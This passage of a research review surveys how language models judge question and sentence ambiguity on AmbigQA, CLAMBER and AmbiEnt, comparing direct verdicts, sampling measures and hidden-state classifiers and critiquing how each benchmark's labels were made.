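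Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain such instability differently in *Mapping from Meaning*. They paraphrase questions like "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and split the variation in the answers much as Hou and colleagues do. But they call the variation between paraphrases epistemic uncertainty, not ambiguity, because the paraphrases are all supposed to mean the same thing and a model that understood that meaning would answer them alike.

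Chen and colleagues also intend their edits to preserve meaning, but they interpret the resulting variation in answers as a sign of ambiguity. They reason that small edits push a model from one reading of an ambiguous question to another. The same edits could also push a model from one guess to another when it lacks the knowledge to answer. Cox and colleagues found that sampling answers across paraphrases made uncertainty a better predictor of wrong answers, as one would expect if the variation often reflects guessing.

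Cox and colleagues' data can't fully separate sensitivity to wording from ambiguity either. Half of their test questions came from Natural Questions, where Min and colleagues' annotators found several answers for about half of the questions they examined. Some of what Cox and colleagues count as sensitivity to wording may therefore be unlabeled ambiguity.

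## Ten models asked outright whether AmbigQA questions are ambiguous

Asking a model directly whether a question is ambiguous takes only one reply per question and avoids the problem of unstable answers. Su and Cardie did this with ten models on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 labeled ambiguous and 425 labeled clear. Six of the models are from OpenAI, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family.

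The prompt describes an ambiguous question as one that can be interpreted in several ways, has several possible correct answers, lacks the context to settle its meaning, or could refer to different entities, periods or contexts. The model labels the question as ambiguous or not, explains why briefly, and lists the interpretations if it finds more than one. Su and Cardie ran every question with and without retrieved Wikipedia passages.

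### Verdicts on ambiguous and clear questions

The table shows the percentages of ambiguous and unambiguous questions that each model judged correctly, and the average of the two. For a yes-or-no detector, this average equals AUROC, so a score of 50 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Ambiguous | Clear | Average | Ambiguous, with passages | Clear, with passages | Average, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
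| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 48.2 | 61.9 | 74.8 | 52.5 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 38.1 | 59.2 | 62.4 | 64.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 94.1 | 54.6 | 26.8 | 91.1 | 59.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 39.5 | 52.4 | 81.4 | 21.2 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 50.8 | 55.6 | 48.0 | 71.3 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 58.6 | 59.9 | 44.9 | 79.5 | 62.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8 | 69.6 | 62.2 | 64.0 | 70.4 | 67.2 |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7 | 38.4 | 53.6 | 63.3 | 61.4 | 62.4 |
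| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 31.8 | 50.8 | 56.0 | 60.7 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 36.7 | 52.4 | 69.4 | 42.8 | 56.1 |

Without passages, eight of the ten models flagged 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous questions, but also 41 to 68 percent of the clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B flagged about 70 percent of the ambiguous questions and 68 percent of the clear ones, so its answers were almost unrelated to the human labels.

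GPT-4 had the opposite bias. It flagged only 86 of the 575 ambiguous questions (15 percent) and 6 percent of the clear ones. About 77 percent of its flags were right, the highest precision of the ten models.

Flagging every question in this set as ambiguous would give an F1 of 0.73, and no model reaches that. GPT-4o without passages and GPT-4.1 with passages come closest, both at 0.71. Claude Sonnet with passages has the highest Cohen's kappa, about 0.34.

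A model's bias also depends heavily on the prompt. Lee and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B on their own relabeled questions, with a different instruction about ambiguity. Judging from its F1 scores, it flagged about half of the ambiguous questions and a third of the clear ones. With the same prompt, the older Llama-2-7B flagged every question. The labels and questions differ from Su and Cardie's, but probably not enough to explain why Qwen flagged half as many clear questions as in their test.

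These verdicts match the labels slightly less well than the better sampling methods. In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna write five rewrites of each AmbigQA question and measured how much small models' answers depended on the rewrite. This measure had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.67, against 0.49 to 0.50 for the spread of answers to the original question. The comparison puts direct verdicts at a slight disadvantage, because a yes or no can't rank one flagged question above another. Two of the paper's three sets of answering models had also been trained on AmbigQA.

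### Are the false alarms really missed ambiguities?

Su and Cardie also asked the models whether 2,460 AmbigQA rewrites of the ambiguous questions were ambiguous. Each rewrite is supposed to have only one reading, so the answers help to check whether the models were picking up readings that the annotators had missed.

| Average share flagged by the ten models | Without passages | With passages |
|---|---|---|
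| Questions labeled ambiguous | 62% | 59% |
| Questions labeled clear | 49% | 38% |
| Rewrites | 47% | 52% |

Without passages, the models flagged nearly half of the rewrites as ambiguous, almost as often as they flagged questions labeled clear. Some rewrites do leave details open, but it is unlikely that so many are still ambiguous after someone edited them to remove the ambiguity. Most of the false alarms probably occur because the models call questions ambiguous too readily. The prompt may encourage this, because almost any name "could refer to different entities".

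### Why passages push models towards "clear"

When given passages, eight of the ten models recognized more of the clear questions, and six caught fewer of the ambiguous ones. The share of ambiguous questions that GPT-4o caught fell by 18 points. Su and Cardie conclude that the models treat the presence of passages as a sign that the question can be answered, and so call it clear. If the models were reasoning about the content, the passages should have helped them find more readings of the question.

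The prompt's wording may contribute, because it describes an unambiguous question as one that contains enough context to determine its meaning, and a model could count the passages as part of that context. The passages may also cover only one reading of an ambiguous question, which would hide the others.

Passages seem to do more than show that a question can be answered, since that alone should reduce flags on every kind of question. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen2.5-7B flagged far more rewrites when they had passages. For the other eight models, passages cut flags by an average of 15 points on clear questions, 6 points on ambiguous ones and less than 1 point on rewrites. The passages given with a rewrite were probably those retrieved for the original question, so they would still describe the other readings.

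This pattern suggests that the models made some use of the passages' content. The average of the two accuracies rose for every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, and across all ten models it rose from 56 to 60. So the passages made the models more likely to call a question "clear", but also made their verdicts somewhat more accurate.

### Reasons for a flag

Su and Cardie also compared the kinds of ambiguity that models and people identify. They use six types, plus "other" for the remaining cases.

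| Type | Example | What is left open |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Who was the president? | The year |
| Identity | Who is Ben Stone? | Which of several characters with that name |
| Version | Who played Annie? | The 1982, 1999 or 2014 film |
| Scope | Where did fighting happen in WWI? | A continent, a front or a single battle |
| Semantic | What is the flower of the dead in Spanish? | A literal translation or a cultural symbol |
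| Locale | When does *MasterChef Junior* start in 2018? | The American or British broadcast |

For each ambiguous question that a model had correctly flagged, GPT-5 classified the model's explanation into one or more types of ambiguity. Almost all the models cited identity more often than people did, version somewhat more often, and scope far less often. GPT-4 overused identity the most, although its distribution without passages is based on only about 86 questions.

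A model can therefore agree with the human label for a different reason than the annotators had. For example, it might flag "Who played Annie?" because many characters are called Annie, while the annotators had three film versions of one musical in mind. The flag would count as correct, and the usual measures, such as F1 and AUROC, would not reveal the mismatch. But if the model then asked which character the user meant, the answer "the orphan in the musical" would still leave three possible films.

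The size of the difference in reasons is uncertain because Su and Cardie don't explain how they obtained the human distribution. AmbigQA's annotators never named a type of ambiguity, so the types must have been inferred afterwards. If they were inferred from the rewrites, the comparison is between a model's explanation and an edit to a question, and the two may differ in emphasis.

The models' distributions cover only the questions they flagged, while the human distribution may cover all the ambiguous questions. If so, models could appear to underuse scope just because they more often fail to flag questions where scope is the problem.

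Using GPT-5 as the judge adds further doubt, because Su and Cardie report no human check of its classifications and it comes from the same developer as six of the models it judged. Some categories are also hard to tell apart. For instance, the two readings of the Simpsons question could count as two versions of one work or as a difference in scope.

The dispute about AmbigQA's labels also affects scope more than any other type. Lee and colleagues' reasoning about the bristlecone pine would make Europe, the Western Front and a single battle compatible answers to the question about the First World War. A narrower idea of ambiguity may therefore partly explain why the models tend not to cite scope.

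Newer models can name types of ambiguity well when told what to look for. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) planted three ambiguities in each business task, gave the models a list of types with examples, and required exactly three types in reply. Precision was 0.88 for GPT-5.1 and 0.92 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every task was ambiguous and the models had the list, so these figures don't measure false alarms or which reasons a model gives unprompted.

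### From verdict to behavior

When Su and Cardie told the same models to answer the questions directly, their ambiguity judgments had almost no visible effect on the responses. Without passages, the models asked clarifying questions in an average of 1.2 percent of responses to ambiguous questions and 0.9 percent of responses to clear ones. GPT-4o had flagged 80 percent of the ambiguous questions but asked for clarification on 0.5 percent of them.

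Claude Haiku asked clarifying questions most often, but about as often for clear questions (5.4 percent of responses) as for ambiguous ones (4.9 percent). When it was given passages, these rates fell to 0.5 percent for clear questions and 2.4 percent for ambiguous ones.

Another model, GPT-5 nano, counted the clarifying questions, and its records are not fully consistent. For GPT-4.1 on clear questions without passages, it recorded an answer in 99.5 percent of responses and no refusals or clarifying questions. The share of responses with only an answer should therefore be 99.5 percent too, but GPT-5 nano recorded 93.4 percent. An error of this size, about 6 points, could explain small differences between models but not a gap of 80 points.

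Su and Cardie suggest that models learn not to mention ambiguity because training rewards answers that people rate as helpful, but they don't test this explanation. The instruction to answer directly may be enough to discourage clarifying questions.

### Tests of newer models

The OpenAI models in Su and Cardie's study range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1. Su and Cardie identify their Claude models as version 3.5, but one appendix table lists version 4.5, so it is unclear which versions produced the results. All ten models are now well behind the strongest ones.

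Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 1,142 ambiguous AmbigQA questions without telling the models that the questions were ambiguous. A simulated user had one reading in mind and corrected the model if it assumed another. They ran each question once for every reading, which made 3,649 conversations.

GPT-5.4 avoided both wrong assumptions and needless questions in 31.8 percent of its conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 30.5 percent. A model that always answered immediately under one valid reading would be right in 31.3 percent of conversations, or one per question. Both results are consistent with the models nearly always picking a reading and answering.

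When the prompt told GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected ambiguity, its wrong assumptions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83, and the penalty score for irrelevant questions rose from 0.02 to 0.91. So the model could find many of the ambiguities, but it also asked about things that didn't matter to the user. This resembles the high false alarm rates of the older models' verdicts.

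Dutta and colleagues also used INTENT-SIM, which samples simulated user replies, to decide when GPT-5.4 should ask a clarifying question. With an entropy threshold of 0.5, wrong assumptions rose slightly, to 0.86 per conversation.

Research agents, which search for sources and write long reports, show a similar tendency. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred details such as dates, places and technical terms in research questions. They gave the altered questions to three agents, one of them GPT-5.4 with search tools. Most often, the agents' responses gave no indication that anything was missing. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and carried on.

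A model that doesn't flag an edited question is not necessarily wrong. Removing the reference to the COVID-19 pandemic from a question about home delivery of HIV drugs makes it broader, but a reader may still find it clear. Wen and colleagues checked that the edited questions were natural and lacked the detail meant to be removed, but not whether people would consider them ambiguous.

None of these studies measures a newer model's verdicts on both ambiguous and clear AmbigQA questions. Tang and colleagues prompted GPT-5.5 to choose between answering, asking and abstaining, but they scored its choices against the model's knowledge, not human labels. It is therefore unclear whether the newest models still flag about half of the clear questions when asked if they are ambiguous.

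### Reading ambiguity from a few neurons

A model's hidden states might also contain information about ambiguity that is missing from its verdict. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, tested for this in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states of one middle layer over all the tokens in each question, then trained a simple classifier on the averages for 400 ambiguous and 400 clear questions.

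They then ranked the neurons (the numbers in the hidden state) by their weight in the classifier, and added random noise to the top ones to see which mattered most. One neuron stood out in each of Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and three stood out in Llama 3.1 8B. A new classifier using only these neurons worked almost as well as the full one.

Zhang and colleagues reran earlier methods on the same 2,000 AmbigQA test items, half of them ambiguous. CLAM shows the model labeled examples and asks whether a new question is ambiguous, while the prompts from the CLAMBER benchmark tell it to either answer or ask a clarifying question. INFOGAIN, the measure used in APA, is how much a model's uncertainty falls after the question is rewritten. The table shows the percentage of items that each method classified correctly.

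| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAM | 53.0 | 60.3 | 49.3 |
| CLAMBER prompt, no examples | 49.6 | 52.6 | 51.9 |
| CLAMBER prompt, examples with reasoning | 50.9 | 52.0 | 48.4 |
| INFOGAIN | 59.5 | 54.3 | 55.8 |
| One to three neurons | 90.3 | 88.6 | 92.0 |
| Full hidden state | 93.3 | 90.7 | 95.3 |

The neurons' scores look far better than any others reported on AmbigQA, but they come from an easier task. The "clear" items are rewrites of the ambiguous questions, not questions that people labeled clear. For example, "Who won MVP at the NBA All-Star game in 2018?" is a rewrite of a question that doesn't mention the NBA. A classifier can separate the two groups by detecting the added details, or by length alone.

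Averaging over tokens makes question length especially easy for a classifier to detect. If a neuron takes a large, nearly constant value on the first token and stays near zero on the rest, its average over n tokens is that value divided by n. That average would measure only the question's length. Zhang and colleagues don't compare their classifiers with one that uses only length.

Two of their other checks don't rule out length detection. The same neurons work on SituatedQA, a second dataset, but its clear questions are also longer versions of the ambiguous ones, with a date or place added. The classifiers trained on AmbigQA labeled 89 to 99 percent of 1,000 trivia questions clear, but trivia questions tend to be long and detailed, so a classifier that only detected length could produce the same result.

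Staliūnaitė and colleagues' hidden-state classifiers, using the same Llama model, reached an AUROC of 0.73 on AmbigQA's original labels, where the clear items are separate questions rather than rewrites of the ambiguous ones. Zhang and colleagues' 90.7 percent corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.91, and their use of rewrites probably explains much of the difference.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the values of these neurons while the models were answering. Llama then refused or asked for clarification on 52 percent of the ambiguous questions it had previously answered directly, Mistral on 18 percent and Gemma on 13 percent. The neurons clearly affect behavior, but the new responses don't always concern ambiguity. For example, when asked who the current prime minister of Iraq is, Gemma originally gave a name, but after the change it replied that it had no access to real-time information.

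## CLAMBER's eight kinds of ambiguity

AmbigQA contains only factual questions from a search engine. The benchmark *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) also covers requests for advice, unclear pronouns, invented names and puzzles with two solutions. Its 12,134 queries come from seven older datasets. Of these, 6,352 are labeled clear and 5,782 are labeled ambiguous, and the ambiguous ones are divided into eight categories.

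| Category | What makes the query unclear | Example | Source | Ambiguous | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | A name the model doesn't know | Find the price of Samsung Chromecast. | ALCUNA | 684 | 547 |
| Contradiction | Worked examples that fit two rules | A sorting task with a hidden rule | AmbiTask | 600 | 600 |
| Lexical | A term with several meanings | Tell me about the source of Nile. | AmbER, AmbiPun | 815 | 921 |
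| Semantic | A pronoun that could mean several people | When did he land on the moon? | AmbiCoref | 400 | 400 |
| Whom | A missing personal detail | Suggest me some gifts for my mother. | AmbigQA, Dolly | 762 | 3,884, shared |
| When | A missing time | How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup? | AmbigQA, Dolly | 779 | shared |
| Where | A missing place | Tell me how to reach New York. | AmbigQA, Dolly | 487 | shared |
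| What | Any other missing detail | Real name of gwen stacy in spiderman? | AmbigQA, Dolly | 1,255 | shared |

### How the queries got their labels

The unfamiliar category uses names that no model can have learned, so there is no need to find out what each model knows. The names come from ALCUNA, which invented them by altering real entities. A query counts as ambiguous if it contains an invented name, such as "What is the latitude of the habitat of inyidiidae?", and as clear if it is about a real entity. But a person reading the inyidiidae question would understand what it asks, without hesitating between two meanings, and just wouldn't know the creature. The label therefore shows that a query contains an invented name, not that it is ambiguous in AmbigQA's sense.

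In the contradiction category, the model must output X if a sentence contains a certain kind of word and Y if not, and it has to infer the kind of word from two examples. "The critic is in the restaurant" gets X and "The butterfly is in the river" gets Y, so the rule could be about humans or indoor places. For "The boar is in the theatre", a rule about humans gives Y and a rule about indoor places gives X. The examples fit both rules, so they don't contradict each other, despite the category's name. Anyone who works through the task will find the same two readings, so these labels match a human sense of ambiguity, even though a template produced them.

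The weakness is that a detector could learn to tell the ambiguous and clear versions apart by their templates, without detecting any ambiguity. The ambiguous version lists two possible categories with an instruction to infer the right one, while the clear version names the category.

For the lexical category, GPT-4 wrote queries around ambiguous names from AmbER and pun words from AmbiPun. For example, "The source of Nile" can mean the river's origin or a board game. Other queries are less convincing, such as "What are some common symptoms of someone who is moped?" Its clarifying question is about whether the user means a gloomy person or a motorbike, but the word "someone" already rules out the motorbike.

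The pronoun queries come from AmbiCoref, which pairs sentences whose verbs differ in how much they limit who a pronoun can refer to. One query labeled ambiguous asks who wanted more food in "Matthew bought Joshua a pizza after he asked for more food." One labeled clear asks who placed the order in "Matthew made Joshua a square pizza before he submitted the order." Many readers would probably take "he" in the first sentence to be Joshua, since Joshua gets the pizza. AmbiCoref builds on research into how people perceive such sentences, but the labels are based on how each sentence was designed, not on readers' answers.

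The four missing-detail categories take some of their queries from AmbigQA, where a question is labeled ambiguous if annotators found several answers. The rest come from Dolly, a collection of human-written instructions. GPT-4 first labeled each Dolly query as ambiguous or clear, and people then checked the labels. For example, "Give me the steps to purchase a new pair of shoes" is ambiguous because the user hasn't said whether they want to shop online.

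Lee and colleagues would dispute many of these labels. They labeled 1,013 Dolly queries for QuireQA and found only four ambiguous. They classed 948 as open, meaning that the query has one meaning but many acceptable answers. Their selection from Dolly may differ from CLAMBER's, but the request for gifts fits their description of an open query, because it has only one meaning even though more detail would improve the answer. They also object that the categories overlap, since "How should I organize my desk?" could be missing both a personal detail and a "what" detail.

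Four language experts checked the label on each query, and a fifth settled any differences. They could see the existing labels, so their judgments were not independent. Two of the paper's authors then reviewed 50 queries from each category and judged 92.4 percent of the labels correct on average. The paper's only agreement statistic, a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.70, measures agreement about the quality of clarifying questions that models wrote, not how often two people would independently agree that a query is ambiguous.

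### Verdicts from the models of 2024

Zhang and colleagues tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and four open models of the Llama 2 generation. Newer models have long since surpassed all five. Half of the test queries were ambiguous, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The paper reports 3,600 test queries, but its category counts add up to 3,200.

Each flag is the model's direct verdict, not the result of comparing sampled answers or readings. Most prompts told the model either to answer or to ask a clarifying question, and asking counted as a flag. Only one told the model to decide first whether the query was ambiguous. Su and Cardie's tests showed that models can recognize an ambiguity and still answer, so results from the other prompts may understate how often the models noticed ambiguity.

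ChatGPT correctly judged whether a query was ambiguous 54.3 percent of the time when it had no examples and did not reason first. Reasoning before the verdict raised this to 57.4 percent, two worked examples lowered it to 51.7 percent, and both together gave 53.6 percent. ChatGPT needed about twelve examples to do better than it did with none. The other models averaged between 46 and 52 percent and tended to flag most queries as ambiguous. Su and Cardie later found the same tendency in most of the models they tested on AmbigQA.

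The table shows accuracy by category when the prompt contained two examples and no reasoning. The last column gives the score for a program that never flags a question as ambiguous.

| Category | ChatGPT | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B | Never flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 60.0 | 49.5 | 52.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Contradiction | 39.0 | 50.0 | 14.8 | 50.0 | 50 |
| Lexical | 58.8 | 51.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 50 |
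| Semantic | 50.8 | 50.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50 |
| Whom | 68.8 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 29.9 | 80 |
| When | 65.0 | 22.6 | 24.8 | 27.0 | 80 |
| Where | 63.1 | 22.2 | 24.9 | 26.5 | 80 |
| What | 65.4 | 22.5 | 24.5 | 27.5 | 80 |

On contradictions, ChatGPT made 244 errors in 400 queries, and 82 percent of the errors were misses. It therefore missed all 200 ambiguous queries in the category and wrongly flagged 44 of the 200 clear ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training pushed it to answer every request. The template may also be responsible, because it instructs the model to infer the category, and a model that picks one and answers is following that instruction.

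Llama-2-13B's accuracy of 14.8 percent is even stranger, because reversing all its verdicts would have made it right 85 percent of the time. It evidently responded to some difference between the two kinds of query, and the most obvious difference is the template wording.

On pronouns, every model scored between 48 and 55 percent with every prompt, not much better than chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't use context to work out what a pronoun refers to. If readers also disagree with some of the labels, as seems likely for the pizza sentence, even a model that understood pronouns perfectly would lose points.

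### Why 65 percent is a poor score for missing details

ChatGPT scored between 63 and 69 percent on the missing-detail categories. A model that never flagged a query as ambiguous would score about 80 percent, because each of these tests has about 200 ambiguous queries and 800 clear ones. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe ChatGPT's results on these categories as excellent.

The published accuracy and F1 are enough to calculate how many queries ChatGPT flagged. If h is the number of hits, p the number of correct passes and e the number of errors, the average of the F1 scores for ambiguous and clear queries is

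F1 = ½ [2h/(2h + e) + 2p/(2p + e)]

In the "what" category, ChatGPT classified about 654 of 1,000 queries correctly and 346 incorrectly, with an F1 of 0.505. These figures imply that it correctly flagged 53 ambiguous queries and correctly left 601 clear ones unflagged. The paper calls its F1 "weighted", but its figures match a plain average of the F1 scores for ambiguous and clear queries. The same calculation gives nearly the same number of correctly unflagged queries in the other categories, as expected, because the categories share their clear queries.

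| Queries | Share that ChatGPT flagged |
|---|---|
| Missing a personal detail | 43% |
| Missing another detail ("what") | 27% |
| Missing a time | 25% |
| Missing a place | 15% |
| Clear | 25% |

Only queries that lack a personal detail were flagged noticeably more often than clear ones. ChatGPT flagged queries that lack a place less often than clear queries. It was more accurate than the open models because it flagged fewer queries overall and most queries in the test are clear.

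A model could also correctly flag a question as ambiguous for the wrong reason. Human judges found about half of ChatGPT's clarifying questions helpful. One query was for the dry mass of a seed of "Dicent canadensis", an invented species. ChatGPT changed the name to the real plant *Dicentra canadensis* and asked whether the user wanted the average mass or the mass of one particular seed. This response counts as a hit because ChatGPT asked a clarifying question.

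### Agreement among repeated verdicts

The 2024 tests use sampling only to measure confidence. Zhang and colleagues drew four candidate answers per query and treated agreement among them as the model's confidence in its verdict. They computed an AUROC for how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, not how well it separates ambiguous queries from clear ones.

The AUROCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.57, so a verdict that a model gave in all four samples was hardly more reliable than one that varied between them. The ranking is also coarse, because four samples of a yes-or-no verdict allow only three levels of agreement (two, three or four alike).

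Reasoning and examples did change how confident the models were. For ChatGPT, the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over confidence levels, fell from 30 points to 16 with reasoning and to 13 with examples. For Llama-2-13B, it rose from 28 points to about 45 with either. Zhang and colleagues warn that these techniques can make a small model overconfident.

### Newer models on the same categories

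*TIPS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer open models on a harder version of the task, in which they had to label each CLAMBER query as clear or name its kind of ambiguity. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the nine labels. Random guessing would score about 10 out of 100.

| Model | Prompt only | With examples | With examples and reasoning | Classifier on hidden states |
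|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.8 | 26.8 | 26.4 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.8 | 35.2 | 33.8 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.5 | 33.7 | 35.8 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 36.0 | 42.1 | 40.0 | 41.9 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 44.2 | 42.2 | 44.0 | 37.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 44.5 | 44.0 | 45.3 | 37.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 27.0 | 30.3 | 25.9 | 38.1 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 32.2 | 32.2 | 19.7 | 37.4 |

The newer models score much better than chance, but none reaches 50. Reasoning still doesn't reliably help. Some of the low scores may reflect formatting, because Jiang and colleagues counted a reply without a recognizable label as an error. These scores can't be compared directly with the 2024 accuracies, since a model can correctly flag a query as ambiguous and still choose the wrong category.

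The last column comes from a classifier that uses the model's hidden states, without prompting the model for a verdict. Jiang and colleagues treat the hidden state of each token in the query as a point in space. They connect points that lie within a certain distance of each other, then gradually increase that distance. They record the distances at which separate clusters merge and at which loops form and fill in. For example, three points on a line at positions 0, 1 and 5 would merge at distances 1 and 4, for an average of 2.5. They trained a simple classifier on seven numbers of this kind from each of 2,240 labeled queries.

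This classifier correctly labeled all the contradictory queries, 90 to 97.5 percent of the ambiguous pronouns and 66 to 81 percent of the lexical ambiguities. But it also put 67 to 73 percent of the clear queries in one of the ambiguous categories, and these would be false alarms if it were used as a yes-or-no detector.

This is partly because training gave all nine labels equal weight, so the clear queries counted for only a ninth of the total. The classifier may also have learned to recognize which dataset a query came from. AmbiCoref's clear sentences look almost the same as its ambiguous ones, so a classifier that recognized only the dataset would label nearly all the ambiguous pronouns correctly but mislabel the clear ones as ambiguous. Contradictory queries are even easier to recognize because they are long prompts that contain examples.

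Lee and colleagues tested CLAMBER's categories differently, by putting them in a prompt and scoring the model's verdicts against their own QuireQA labels. Qwen2.5-14B had an F1 of 69.6 for ambiguous queries and 36.7 for clear ones, which implies that it flagged nearly all the ambiguous queries and roughly three-quarters of the clear ones. When the prompt used Lee and colleagues' own four classes instead, the scores were 75.3 and 64.8. Those classes had an advantage because the labels follow them, but one would also expect false alarms from CLAMBER's definition, which treats a request for gift ideas as ambiguous.

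### Sampling-based flags

Answer disagreement might match CLAMBER's labels on requests for advice, where answers vary widely. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) uses it to label such requests for training data without human annotators. Several different models answer each request, a program groups the answers by meaning, and an entropy of 0.45 or more across the groups counts as a flag. If five models answer, a 4–1 split is enough to pass that threshold.

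Yang and colleagues combine entropy with a second model's judgment of whether the request is complete. They added this judgment because they found that some requests get varied answers but are answerable under reasonable assumptions, while others get consistent answers despite a missing detail. If the judgment conflicts with the entropy, a third model decides.

The main studies of reading disagreement, by Hou and colleagues, Zhang and Choi, and Nahum and colleagues, did not use CLAMBER, and neither did Chen and colleagues' tests of small rewordings. The closest result is the 58 percent accuracy of Li and colleagues' detector, which compares reworded versions of a query. Li and colleagues didn't group the versions by reading, so the result doesn't show how well entropy over readings would match the labels.

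The way the labels were made suggests that results would vary by category. A contradictory query has two readings, which a model could list. A question about inyidiidae has only one, so a perfect detector would give it an entropy of 0 and be scored as missing an ambiguous query. For gift requests, the score would depend on whether the grouping step counted "gifts for a mother who gardens" and "gifts for a mother who reads" as different readings or as one request with different details.

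## Ambiguous sentence pairs in AmbiEnt

AmbigQA and CLAMBER consist of questions and requests. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, a benchmark of ordinary statements. It uses natural language inference, the task of deciding how one sentence (the hypothesis) relates to another (the premise). The relation is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the two can't both be true, and neutral otherwise.

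In one pair, the premise is "John and Anna are married" and the hypothesis is "John and Anna are not a couple." The premise contradicts the hypothesis if it means that they are married to each other, but is neutral if it means only that each of them is married, possibly to someone else. AmbiEnt gives the pair both labels and includes a rewrite of the premise for each, "married to each other" and "both married".

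A pair counts as ambiguous only if its readings lead to different labels. Annotators therefore don't have to list everything a sentence could mean, but ambiguity becomes a property of the pair instead of the sentence. If the hypothesis were "Anna has never been married", the premise would contradict it under both readings, so the pair would count as clear. QuireQA has a similar rule for questions whose readings all lead to the same answers.

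### How linguists labeled the pairs

AmbiEnt has 1,645 sentence pairs, of which 35.2 percent are ambiguous. Liu and colleagues wrote 142 of the pairs or took them from linguistics textbooks and older datasets. For the rest, they started with older pairs that two annotators had labeled differently and used InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to write new pairs in the same pattern. They kept the new pairs for which a small classifier gave at least two labels a probability of 5 percent or more. This method favors the kinds of ambiguity that had already caused disagreement.

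Thirty-seven linguistics students labeled 2,616 of the new pairs. Two students independently chose every label that fit each pair and, if they chose more than one, provided a rewrite for each label. They could also discard badly written pairs. Some of the paper's authors then merged the two annotations and added readings that both students had missed. The authors dropped pairs that depended on vagueness, such as whether a man who is six feet tall is "tall". This process left 1,503 new pairs.

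Four of the authors labeled the same 50 pairs to measure their agreement. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, was 0.65 for entailment, 0.62 for contradiction and 0.44 for neutral. These figures measure agreement on each label, not how often the four agreed that a pair was ambiguous.

### People who choose different labels can see the same readings

Liu and colleagues then gave each ambiguous pair to nine crowd workers. The workers first chose a single label for the pair. Next, they saw only the ambiguous sentence and three candidate readings of it, usually two AmbiEnt rewrites and a distractor, and marked each reading as possible or not. Finally, they labeled the pair again with each reading in place of the ambiguous sentence.

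The table shows the workers' labels for six pairs. The shares come from a sample of 100 ambiguous pairs. Another 14 percent of the ambiguities were of other kinds.

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Two readings | Labels for the original pair | Labels for each reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | 45% | "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" as a worry or as bad news | 7 neutral, 2 contradiction | 9 neutral; 9 contradiction |
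| Lexical | 20% | "Married" separately or to each other | 5 neutral, 4 contradiction | 7 neutral and 2 entailment; 9 contradiction |
| Syntactic | 9% | "More interesting seminars" as more seminars or as more interesting ones | 7 entailment, 2 neutral | 9 entailment; 9 neutral |
| Scopal | 8% | "Not banned in many schools" as many schools without a ban or as a denial that many have one | 4 neutral, 5 contradiction | 9 neutral; 9 contradiction |
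| Coreference | 3% | "Next December", said in March, as next year's or this year's | 3 entailment, 2 neutral, 4 contradiction | 9 entailment; 9 contradiction |
| Figurative | 2% | "Difficult to believe" as shocking or as doubtful | 3 entailment, 6 neutral | 9 entailment; 9 neutral |

Fleiss' kappa starts from the share of worker pairs who chose the same label. Nine workers form 36 pairs, and 16 of them agreed on the original sentence about John and Anna. With the wording "both married", 22 pairs agreed, and with "married to each other", all 36 did. Kappa, which averages agreement over all items and corrects for chance, was 0.12 for the original sentences and 0.67 for the versions that stated a specific reading.

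Workers judged the true readings possible 96.7 percent of the time and the distractors 46.7 percent of the time. Accepting a distractor was not always a mistake, because the distractors came from translating the sentence into Yorùbá and back, which sometimes produced a good paraphrase. For example, eight of nine workers accepted "It is March, and they are to be married in December".

People who choose different labels can therefore still recognize the same readings. When allowed only one label, five workers answered as if John and Anna might have other spouses, and four as if they were married to each other. Most of this disagreement disappeared when the sentence made clear which reading was meant. This qualifies the suggestion by Cole and colleagues that ambiguity depends on the interpreter, since people's default readings differ but they largely agree on which readings are possible.

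Linguists had already written out the readings, so the study does not show that ordinary readers would notice the ambiguity by themselves. It also left out pairs the linguists considered unambiguous, so it can't show how often people would see ambiguity in them.

### Three tests of older models

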